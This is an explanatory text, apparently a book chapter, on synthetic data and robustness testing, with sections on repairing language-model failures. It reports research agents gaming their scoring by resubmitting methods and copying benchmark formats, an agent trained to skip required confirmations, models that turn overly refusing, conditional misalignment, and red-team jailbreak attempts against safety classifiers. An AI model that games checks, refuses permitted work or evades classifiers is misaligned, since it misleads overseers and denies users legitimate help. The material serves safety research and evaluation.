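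Although the task was nearly solved, better labels might have kept the generated pictures from making the detector worse. Kühn and colleagues had labelled the pits with software that outlines objects, but it failed on thin scratches. For those, they labelled the whole area in which the generator was supposed to draw the scratch, so the label was often too large. The lenient score fell by only 0.005, which suggests that the detector still found the scratches but marked them less precisely.

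### Randomising a simulator

Developers can let a robot or car practise in a simulator, but it may learn to exploit details that are wrong, such as a friction value that never changes. *Domain randomisation* varies these details from run to run. Let ξ (xi) stand for a simulator's settings, P for the distribution from which the developer draws them, and R(π_θ, ξ) for the total reward that policy π_θ earns under those settings. Training then looks for

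max over θ of E over ξ from P [ R(π_θ, ξ) ]

Domain randomisation applies augmentation to a whole environment. Liu and David distinguish visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. They cite an object detector that did better when its training data included randomised images than when it was trained on real data alone, and a robot hand that OpenAI trained with varying object sizes, masses and friction.

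The developer still has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the real world may fall outside them, and if they are too wide from the start, the policy may learn nothing. For a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube in 2019, OpenAI therefore used *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the ranges only as the hand improves. Every setting starts with a single value, such as a cube width of 5.7 centimetres. From time to time, the training program fixes one setting at the edge of its current range and measures how well the hand does. The program widens the range a little if the hand succeeds often enough and narrows it if the hand fails too often.

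A policy trained entirely in simulation controlled a real robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to move the cube. The hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts on scrambles that took 15 turns to solve, but in only about 20% on the hardest scrambles, which took 26. It could also continue while wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together, although training had included neither condition. This was impressive evidence that wide randomisation can bridge the gap between simulation and reality, but an 80% failure rate on the hardest scrambles would be unacceptable in most products.

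### How many environments, and which ones

Randomising the settings of a single environment may not be enough, because a robot that has practised in one kitchen a million times may have memorised where the cupboards are. Researchers at OpenAI studied this problem with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents on a limited number of levels and tested them on new ones. Agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels to handle new ones well, and in some games up to 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. These numbers apply to those games and the small networks of the time. As with Wang and colleagues' pictures, a network trained repeatedly on the same few examples learns to memorise them.

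Random levels can also waste training time, since most may be too easy. One remedy is to train an adversary that makes the environment harder. Liu and David describe a method in which an adversary disturbs a robot during training, which helped the robot cope with changes in mass or friction. However, an unrestricted adversary will choose impossible tasks, just as an unrestricted failure search finds crashes that no driver could avoid.

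Environment design based on *regret* avoids this by comparing the agent's score with the best achievable score in the same environment:

regret(θ, ξ) = max over π of R(π, ξ) − R(π_θ, ξ)

Here is an invented example with three mazes:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

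An adversary that minimises the agent's score would choose the third maze, where the agent can learn nothing, whereas one that maximises regret would choose the corridor. Once the agent has mastered the corridor, its regret there falls and the adversary has to find another maze.

The best achievable score is usually unknown, so PAIRED, a method Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' scores to estimate regret. The adversary gets a reward when the second agent succeeds where the first one fails. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is zero even when a solution exists, so the adversary gets no reward for choosing it. A developer who knows of such a case, perhaps from an accident report, should add it to the training environments by hand.

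### When wide randomisation makes a policy too cautious

Critics of domain randomisation object that a policy prepared for everything will be too cautious in ordinary conditions. Suppose a car has to be able to stop within 40 metres. With μ (mu) for the friction between tyres and road and g for gravity, its highest safe speed, ignoring reaction time, is

v = √(2 · μ · g · 40)

On a dry road with μ = 0.8, this is 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. On ice with μ = 0.1, it is about 32 kilometres per hour. A policy that can't tell the two apart and has to be safe on both will also drive at 32 kilometres per hour on dry roads.

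Training for the best average doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the training objective penalizes one crash as much as 1,000 slow trips, and driving at 90 on ice always causes a crash. Driving fast then gives a better average only if fewer than one road in 1,000 is icy. If a developer makes one simulated road in ten icy so that the car gets enough practice, the policy will learn to drive slowly everywhere, even if real ice is much rarer than one road in 1,000. Reweighting the simulated trips to match real frequencies would correct this, but the policy would then drive fast and crash on the rare icy road, which the developer may not want.

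The objection is weaker if the policy can find out which conditions it is in. A car can measure how its wheels respond to light braking and slow down only when the road is slippery. The network controlling OpenAI's robot hand had a memory, so it could adjust to the cube and to its own fingers during an attempt. Wide randomisation then teaches the policy to recognise conditions and adapt to them. This works only if the policy can detect the conditions early enough, because a car that first detects ice when braking for a pedestrian has no time to adapt.

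Training a driving policy on a wide range of conditions can make it more cautious, and therefore slower, on ordinary roads. Developers can measure this effect by training a second policy only on ordinary conditions and comparing the two on dry roads. If the widely trained car takes 20% longer for the same trips, its caution accounts for the extra time. Adversarially trained networks have a similar drawback, since they lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. Limiting the training conditions to the car's operational design domain may reduce the slowdown, since a car that never drives in winter doesn't need to practise on ice.

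## Training language models on generated cases and environments

A language model can overcorrect when it is trained to fix a failure. For example, if developers train it to stop giving in to users who are wrong, it may start contradicting users who are right. The generated training data therefore has to include cases in which the model should give in. Every case also needs a good reply, which is harder to supply than a label for a car that a program has pasted onto a road.

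### From one failing conversation to a training set

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe a system that starts from a single example of a failure and retrains the model until the failure becomes rare. One of the failures they worked on was sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Suppose a user asks how many moons Mars has, and the model correctly answers two. The user replies "No, it's three", and the model apologises and agrees. The repair would go roughly like this:

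1. A model reads the conversation and describes the failure, for instance as "gives up a correct answer when the user rejects it without a reason".
2. An agent varies the description, changing at most two things at a time. The user may claim to be an astronomy teacher, or the question may be about a medicine. Bloom turns each description into 20 conversations, and the agent uses the model's failure rates to decide what to vary next.
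3. The agent adds 20 harmless look-alikes for each description. In one, the model has wrongly said three moons and the user corrects it to two.
4. A model writes the desired replies. In the original conversation, the reply would repeat that Mars has two known moons, and in the look-alike it would accept the correction. A rule or a judge model discards bad replies, such as one that gives the right number and then apologises for it.
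5. The agent mixes in ordinary requests, such as summarising an email, with the answers that the model gave before the repair. These help it keep its other skills.
6. The model trains on the mixture, and the agent adjusts the proportions and other settings for the next attempt.

Without the harmless look-alikes, a model could pass every sycophancy test by rejecting all objections. A3 therefore measures both how often the model misbehaves on the harmful cases and how often it is too defensive on the look-alikes.

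Ten rounds produced about 55 descriptions and 1,100 conversations of each kind. The agent excluded from training about a tenth of the descriptions, chosen to differ from the rest. On these, the repaired Qwen model failed in 5.3% of the harmful cases and was too defensive in 1.1% of the harmless ones. On a sycophancy test written by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but 42% is still high, so the repair carried over only partly. Scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

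When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on a synthetic sycophancy dataset from 2023, it became more sycophantic, both on their own cases and on the outside test. The settings chosen for Qwen also didn't work for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on one knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, the agent made 85% of Llama's training data ordinary requests, but the sycophancy failure rate then fell by only a little over two percentage points. The researchers suggest adding such repairs to a model's general training instead of applying them afterwards.

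### Imitation, preferences and rewards

The simplest way to train on the desired replies is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. For a conversation x and a desired reply with the words a₁, a₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σ log π_θ(a_t | x, a₁ … a_{t−1})

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to the next word. This makes the desired reply more likely but never uses the bad one.

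*Preference optimisation* uses both. Write y⁺ for the reply that sticks to two moons, y⁻ for the one that gives in, and π₀ for the model before training. A common version minimises

−log σ( β · [log(π_θ(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π_θ(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant such as 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.626. It also falls if both probabilities drop and the bad one drops further, so the model may end up writing some third reply that nobody wanted.

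In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several replies, a check scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write the desired reply, but any errors in the scores also affect what the model learns.

### Ten failures and an automated researcher

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the job of finding repairs to AI agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026 the study also appeared as a blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" fits the results better than "reliably", because the agents worked only on failures that public benchmarks already measure:

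| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Contradicts, under pressure, what it says when asked neutrally |
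| Hallucination | Makes claims that the given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using small open models with about two to seven billion parameters. They read the literature, wrote training programs and ran each for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model or to use benchmark questions. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

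share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

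In the most effective repair for deception, the agent wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. For example, one prompt might say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the other that it is Canberra. When the statement was false, the desired reply corrected it and gave the answer the model gives when asked the question without the planted statement. When the statement was true, the desired reply continued without a correction, so a model that contradicted every statement would get the true cases wrong. This method closed 82% of the gap with at most about 2,600 training examples.

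More data generally didn't give better results, and for sycophancy the choice of training method mattered more than the data. When Chen and colleagues allowed only imitation, agents closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could generate any data. Agents that could also train the model to match the full word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and agents without these restrictions closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single search, but the differences are large enough to suggest that generating more examples would not have been sufficient.

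### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety research and had up to eight hours per proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

However, the conditions favoured the agents. The researchers had to submit their proposals untested, while the agents could look at a score and try again, about 150 times per failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how well the chosen method works. If all 150 methods were equally good and noise gave their scores a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be nearly eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They envisage people choosing the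 benchmarks, agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training sets on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive for 60 hours of work, but Sonnet chose the training set by its score on this same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

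### What the repairs damaged

In the paper's tests, scores for following instructions fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the reward-hacking repair lowered the model's arithmetic score by 10 points. If the repairs had no effect on instruction-following and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, since they share the same questions, but the loss is probably real. Anthropic's summary says the agents improved the models "without degrading capabilities", but the capability check rejected a method only if the 95% interval for its score lay entirely below the interval for the original model. In tests with 200 questions, that required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points.

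*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice, especially on tasks that are hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose failures that have benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. Their automatic check missed the drop in instruction-following, but they found and reported it themselves.

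A repair can also make another failure worse. Several of the agents' methods train a model to give the same answer with and without pressure, a form of consistency training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven such methods on 108 models deliberately given known faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on examples of good behaviour increased misbehaviour in the same subject area. After training on good privacy examples, one small Llama model failed 31.2% of privacy tests, compared with 13% after training on general safety examples. Broad alignment tests showed no considerable increase in misbehaviour, so a developer who relied on them could miss the problem.

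Sometimes a model stops failing the usual tests but still fails in other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that had learned to misbehave from examples of insecure code. After training on 10,000 good examples, it gave almost no bad answers on the standard test, but it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions when its instructions resembled those for a coding assistant.

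### Classifiers trained on generated prompts

Developers can also leave the model as it is and add a *safety classifier*, a second model that reads requests and replies and blocks dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content, such as help obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and replies for each category on the list. Software then created more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them in known ways. The researchers also added harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers would not learn to block every question about chemistry.

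Invited attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version of the classifiers without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. But that version refused far more requests than later ones. An improved version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of attacks with these classifiers and 14% without them. The best evidence of security and the best evidence of usability therefore come from different versions.

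*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each reply together with the request. A first stage that takes little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. For a service with ten million exchanges a day, that would be 5,000 flags, compared with 38,000 extra refusals from the first system's increase of 0.38 percentage points. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be below 0.05%. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with nearly 24% for the first.

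The evidence on security is less clear. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design, and two in 226,000 attempts against a classifier that read requests and replies together. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would reveal about four weaknesses on average, and would reveal two or fewer by chance about one time in five. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but experts outside the reward programme found some for an intermediate version.

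### Environments for training agents

An agent that issues refunds or edits files has to learn a sequence of actions, so developers generate whole environments for it to practise in. They can write these environments as code, like τ-bench's shop, so that a program can produce thousands of variants with little effort. A language model can also simulate the environment, as Petri's auditor does. This covers situations nobody has programmed, but the agent then also trains on any mistakes the model makes in simulating customers and tools.

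In either kind, a faulty check can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. τ-bench's check, for instance, doesn't notice when an agent skips the confirmation that the policy requires. Suppose an agent trains on refunds with such a check and makes eight attempts. In four it asks for confirmation, and one of these fails because the simulated customer changes the subject. In the other four it skips the question and always succeeds. A common form of reinforcement learning makes attempts more or less likely according to how far their reward is from the average:

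| Attempts | Average reward | Difference from overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks for confirmation | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| Agent skips the question | 1.00 | +0.125 |

Training would teach the agent to break the policy while raising its success rate on this check from 87.5% to 100%. A developer who tested the repaired agent with the same check would see only an improvement.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they used Petri to score training methods. For a week, 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour in GLM-4-32B, a larger open model. A model can easily look safe in such an audit by refusing more, so the researchers separately checked whether it refused harmless requests. The highest-scoring version got 48.0 but failed that check, and the best version that passed every check got only 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much. In a second run,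 on a model with 72 billion parameters, the four highest-scoring versions refused too much and had also become worse at school arithmetic. The researchers also had to check for gibberish, because the judge model would rate a model that produced only nonsense as harmless.

The agents sometimes exploited the scoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in 10 it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the 39 became a reported method.

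### Training too close to the test

An agent can fit its method to one benchmark without seeing any of the questions, even though the rules forbid copying the benchmark's format. Chen and colleagues tested this by scoring a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The negative figure means the model did worse than before training.

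They then repeated the experiment with three teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the tests they hadn't worked on was close to zero. Refusing more raised scores on two of the benchmarks, and one rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests. When the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, the gains carried over much better. For example, their prompt-injection repair also helped in a held-out test of the model using tools as an agent.

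Davidson and colleagues warn that the same problem can occur when developers generate data to imitate a benchmark. A benchmark covers only part of its subject and often contains wrong labels, so the generated data may reproduce its gaps and errors.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score may stop meaning safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents' methods by benchmark score and audited four per failure with Petri, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7. The top-ranked method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but in the audit it moved the model only 28% of the way from 7.5 to a perfect 1. Petri is a harsh measure because it scores the worst moment in each conversation. For prompt injection, the top-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, but a mid-ranked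 method reached 2.5. Four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the gains in the upper half of the ranking have stopped or only slowed down.

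## Checking that the repair holds and that synthetic data did no harm

A developer can test the retrained system first on new cases from the generator that produced the training data, then on cases from a different generator, then on real cases kept out of training, and finally on tasks it could do before retraining. Generated cases come first because they take little effort to produce, and a system that still fails on them isn't worth taking to a test track.

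Suppose a car's vision network used to miss people lying on the road, and the developer has retrained it on rendered pictures of such people. Here are some invented results:

| Test pictures | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the same renderer | 30% | 2% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 28% | 19% |
| Staged photographs of people lying on a road | 25% | 21% |
| Photographs of ordinary pedestrians | 1.0% | 1.6% |

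If the network fails on new pictures from the same generator that made its training pictures, either it has memorised those pictures or training hardly worked. A pass shows only that the network can now handle the generator's version of the problem. The new pictures also need new 3D models of people, because new camera angles on the old models would test very little.

**Different generator.** The drop from 28% to 19% suggests that much of the improvement depends on the renderer. But the image generator may also have drawn some people badly, so someone has to look at a sample of the failures. Passing this test would have made it less likely that the network had learned one program's quirks, but it would not have ruled out a gap that both programs share, such as never showing a person under a blanket.

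The small improvement on photographs overrides the good result on rendered pictures. If the network had passed on the photographs, that would have been the best evidence for the repair, though only for people and roads like those in the photographs. The developer also has to keep these photographs away from whoever adjusts the renderer, because if the team keeps changing the renderer until the score on the photographs improves, the photographs in effect become training data.

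Raising the miss rate for standing pedestrians from 1.0% to 1.6% can outweigh the benefit of detecting more people lying down, because a car meets far more people standing. If it meets 10,000 standing pedestrians for every person on the ground, the repair causes 60 misses for every 0.04 it prevents.

### How many cases the checks need

Suppose the old failure rate was 2% and the developer hopes to have reduced it to 0.5%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of cases needed for each model is

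n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 860

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, which is called its *power*. In 860 cases, the old model would fail about 17 times and the new one about four times. Such small counts don't follow a bell curve well, and the usual correction raises n to about 990. For a failure a hundred times rarer, the formula gives an n of about 87,000.

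Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the repair causes no new failures, 1.5% of cases will change from failure to success and none will change the other way. Six changes in the same direction would be convincing, because if the models were equally good, six changes would all go the same way only 3% of the time (2 · 0.5⁶). About 530 cases give an 80% chance of seeing at least six changes. The reduction is usually smaller for language models, because a model whose answers vary between runs will also produce some new failures by chance.

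Confirming that old abilities are intact takes many more cases. To have the same chance of noticing a drop in accuracy from 80% to 78%, a developer needs about 6,500 questions per model. Chen and colleagues' automated repairs of language models passed a 200-question check even though they had made the models worse at following instructions.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

Real test cases are often scarce, so developers would like to use blurred or noisy pictures instead. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. The tests of natural changes used only unaltered pictures, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected to reproduce the original ImageNet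 one.

A network that does better on ordinary pictures usually does better on changed ones too, without being any more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β that predicts a network's accuracy on changed pictures from its ordinary accuracy. They defined *effective robustness* as

ρ = accuracy on changed pictures − β(ordinary accuracy)

Suppose a repair raises ordinary accuracy from 76% to 80% and accuracy on changed pictures from 64% to 68%. If β(80%), the expected accuracy on changed pictures for a network with 80% ordinary accuracy, is also 68%, then the effective robustness ρ is zero. The network has become more accurate, but it is no more robust than a typical network with 80% ordinary accuracy.

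Robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). Adversarially trained networks gave steadier answers across neighbouring video frames than expected from their ordinary accuracy, but they had lost so much accuracy that normal networks still did better on those frames. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several kinds of natural change, and the gains were small.

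Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offered a partial explanation, which is that augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble it. They built 30 new corruptions, used a neural network's internal features to measure how much each differed from those in ImageNet-C, and kept the ten most different. They also adjusted the severity so that an ordinary network found both sets about equally hard. The table gives average error rates:

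| Training | ImageNet-C | Unlike corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (adds patches of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix kept 5.3 of its 8.9 points. AugMix contains no blur, but it overlays shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur. Excluding the corruptions named in the test from training is therefore not enough. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out corruptions that look different from the training ones. For a repair, this would mean holding out whole kinds of failing case, as A3's developers did with a tenth of their descriptions.

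Both studies used networks that are now old. More recent networks have trained on web pictures that already include blur, noise and heavy compression, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six stranger distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. A large network that recognised 99.8% of clean pictures recognised only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the stickered pictures. After training on these same distortions, it recognised 80.6% and 67.4%. A developer who tested a repair only on the distortions used in training would see a similar gain even if it did not carry over to anything else.

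However, the best networks matched or beat the best human participants on LAION-C's distortions, which the networks had probably never seen in training, so robustness to unfamiliar artificial changes has improved since 2020.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial weather with real weather. Their networks label every pixel in a street picture, for instance as road or pedestrian. Average performance under artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with performance in real bad conditions. For individual conditions, the correlations varied widely:

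| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it tests. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing networks. This seems to contradict Taori and colleagues, but the 0.76 correlation doesn't separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, and networks that are better at everything would produce a high correlation anyway. The correlation supports using artificial weather to choose between networks, but it is weaker evidence that a repair that helps in artificial fog will help in real fog.

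A small result in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (August 2026) also gives reason for caution. The ranking of differently trained networks on natural changes did not hold on ImageNet-C, though two of the training methods had only one run each in that comparison.

### Traces of the generator

A network can also learn to recognise the generator instead of the object. Suppose every training picture of a person lying on the road is rendered, and every picture of an empty road is a photograph. Rendered pictures may have unusually clean edges and no camera noise. The network can then get every training picture right by answering "person" whenever the noise is missing, and it will miss a person in a photograph.

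Developers can prevent this by rendering empty roads as well, so that being rendered doesn't indicate that an image contains a person. They can also test for it by running the network on rendered and photographed empty roads. If it reports people only on the rendered ones, it has probably learned to treat traces of the renderer as a sign of a person.

The RarePlanes project faced this risk with satellite images. *RarePlanes* (2020) describes a collection of 253 real satellite scenes with 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft, and 50,000 synthetic images with about 630,000 aircraft. IQT Labs, which built the collection, reports in *Synthesizing Robustness* that synthetic data improved the detection of rare aircraft, but real data remained better. It suggests that detectors may concentrate on shadows and the texture of grass instead of the aircraft. This is plausible, but the lab's researchers did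 not measure what the detectors relied on.

Researchers tried to make the synthetic images more realistic with CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to convert pictures from one collection into the style of another and back. It made the light warmer but also replaced much of the grass with dry ground. The synthetic and real images therefore differed in content as well as style. In the first tests, with as few as six real examples of some aircraft types, adding synthetic images improved detection slightly overall. It was still unclear whether CycleGAN helped.

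Generated pictures can also be too clean. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares networks trained on synthetic pictures with networks trained on real ones. SynCLR, trained on synthetic pictures, recognised 80.5% of clean test pictures, and MoCo v3, trained on real ones, recognised 76.7%. When noise was added to the test pictures, SynCLR fell to 43.2% and MoCo v3 to 57.1%. The paper attributes this to the noise and blur in real photographs, which synthetic ones lack. Developers could add such flaws to the generated pictures, but would then have to test with different flaws, for the reason Mintun and colleagues found.

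### Model collapse and vanishing tails

The harm from synthetic data can build up if each new model trains on the previous model's output. The resulting loss of quality and variety is called *model collapse*. It begins with the rare cases, or *tails* of the distribution, which are usually the cases a developer generates data for.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, and one of them shows a person lying on the road. A generator learns the frequencies perfectly and produces 1,000 new examples, which replace the old ones and train the next generator. The chance that none of the new examples shows such a person is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Once the case is gone, no later generator can learn it. The table gives the chance that a case has disappeared:

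| Examples in the real data | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 in 1,000 | under 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 in 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These losses come from chance alone. A generator that also produces typical examples too often would lose rare cases faster. The loss would be hard to see in overall accuracy, because if rare cases make up one in 1,000 test examples, failing all of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

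*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect in language models. After nine generations, each trained on the previous generation's output, one model answered a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When synthetic data were added to the real data instead of replacing them, the models did not collapse. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n examples, and sampling adds a squared error of e each time. If new examples replace the old ones, the expected squared error after k generations is k · e. If they join the old ones, the k-th batch is only 1/k of the collection and shifts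 the average by 1/k as much, so the error is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) · e

With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 · e, however many generations follow. After ten generations, it is 1.55 · e, compared with 10 · e with replacement.

The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of handling the data. People still disagree about which is closer to what developers do. Those who worry about collapse point out that generated text is spreading across the web, where developers collect training data and can't always recognise it. Those who worry less reply that the older human text is still there. Abdel-Azim and colleagues consider synthetic data fairly well established for the later stages of training language models, but say its effects in the first and largest stage are poorly understood.

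Evidence of model collapse from deployed models is hard to interpret, because training on human preferences can also narrow a model's output, even without recursive training on synthetic data. Some commentators blamed model collapse when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins unusually often around April 2026, but the mentions alone don't show that collapse was the cause.

Accumulation also protects averages better than rare cases. If a developer adds nine batches of the same size to the original and only the original contains the person on the road, that person's share of the data falls to a tenth of what it was. A single repair with checked examples carries little risk of collapse. The risk grows if each repaired model generates the training data for the next, and a developer can reduce it by keeping the real failures and setting their share of the training data by hand.

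### Testing a synthetic dataset with few real cases

Instead of arguing about whether synthetic data are harmful in general, a developer can test a particular dataset. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, propose a method that tries to use as few real test cases as possible. The developer trains one model on the real data and another, in the same way, on the real and synthetic data together. For each real test case, the difference is

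δ = loss without synthetic data − loss with synthetic data

A positive δ means that the synthetic data helped on that case. The test assumes that the data had no effect and that δ is therefore as likely to be 0.3 as −0.3, and likewise for any other value. Under that assumption, flipping the signs at random should not change the distribution of δ.

The five invented values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 have an average of 0.18. Only three of the 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these sizes give an average at least that high, so useless data would produce one about 9% of the time.

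The method turns this comparison into a betting game, which allows the tester to stop early or continue without invalidating the result:

1. The tester starts with a wealth of 1, runs both models on a first batch of real cases and averages δ.
2. The computer flips the signs at random and recalculates the average. The tester wins the round if the new average is lower than the original one. The payouts are set so that wealth doesn't grow on average if the synthetic data are useless.
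3. If wealth reaches 10, the tester accepts the synthetic data. A first win raises it to 1.93, and 19 wins in a row are enough.
4. If wealth within a batch falls to half its starting value, the tester moves to a larger batch of fresh cases. If further wins hardly raise it, the next batch has the same size. The remaining wealth carries over.
5. If the real cases run out first, the tester has not shown that the synthetic data help.

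In a game that is fair or unfavorable to the player, the chance of ever multiplying one's wealth by ten is at most 10%. Requiring tenfold growth before accepting data therefore limits the chance of accepting useless data to 10%, however often the tester checks the result. A 5% limit would require twentyfold growth.

However, the guarantee covers only useless data with a symmetric δ, and Tao and colleagues have to assume that synthetic data can't do harm on average. This is a serious gap because the test can miss rare, severe failures, which are what a developer should worry about here. Suppose the data improve the loss by 0.01 in 99% of cases and worsen it by 2 in the other 1%. They are harmful on average, but a batch of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no bad case, and then every δ would be positive and the tester would accept the data. With a batch of 50, the chance is 61%.

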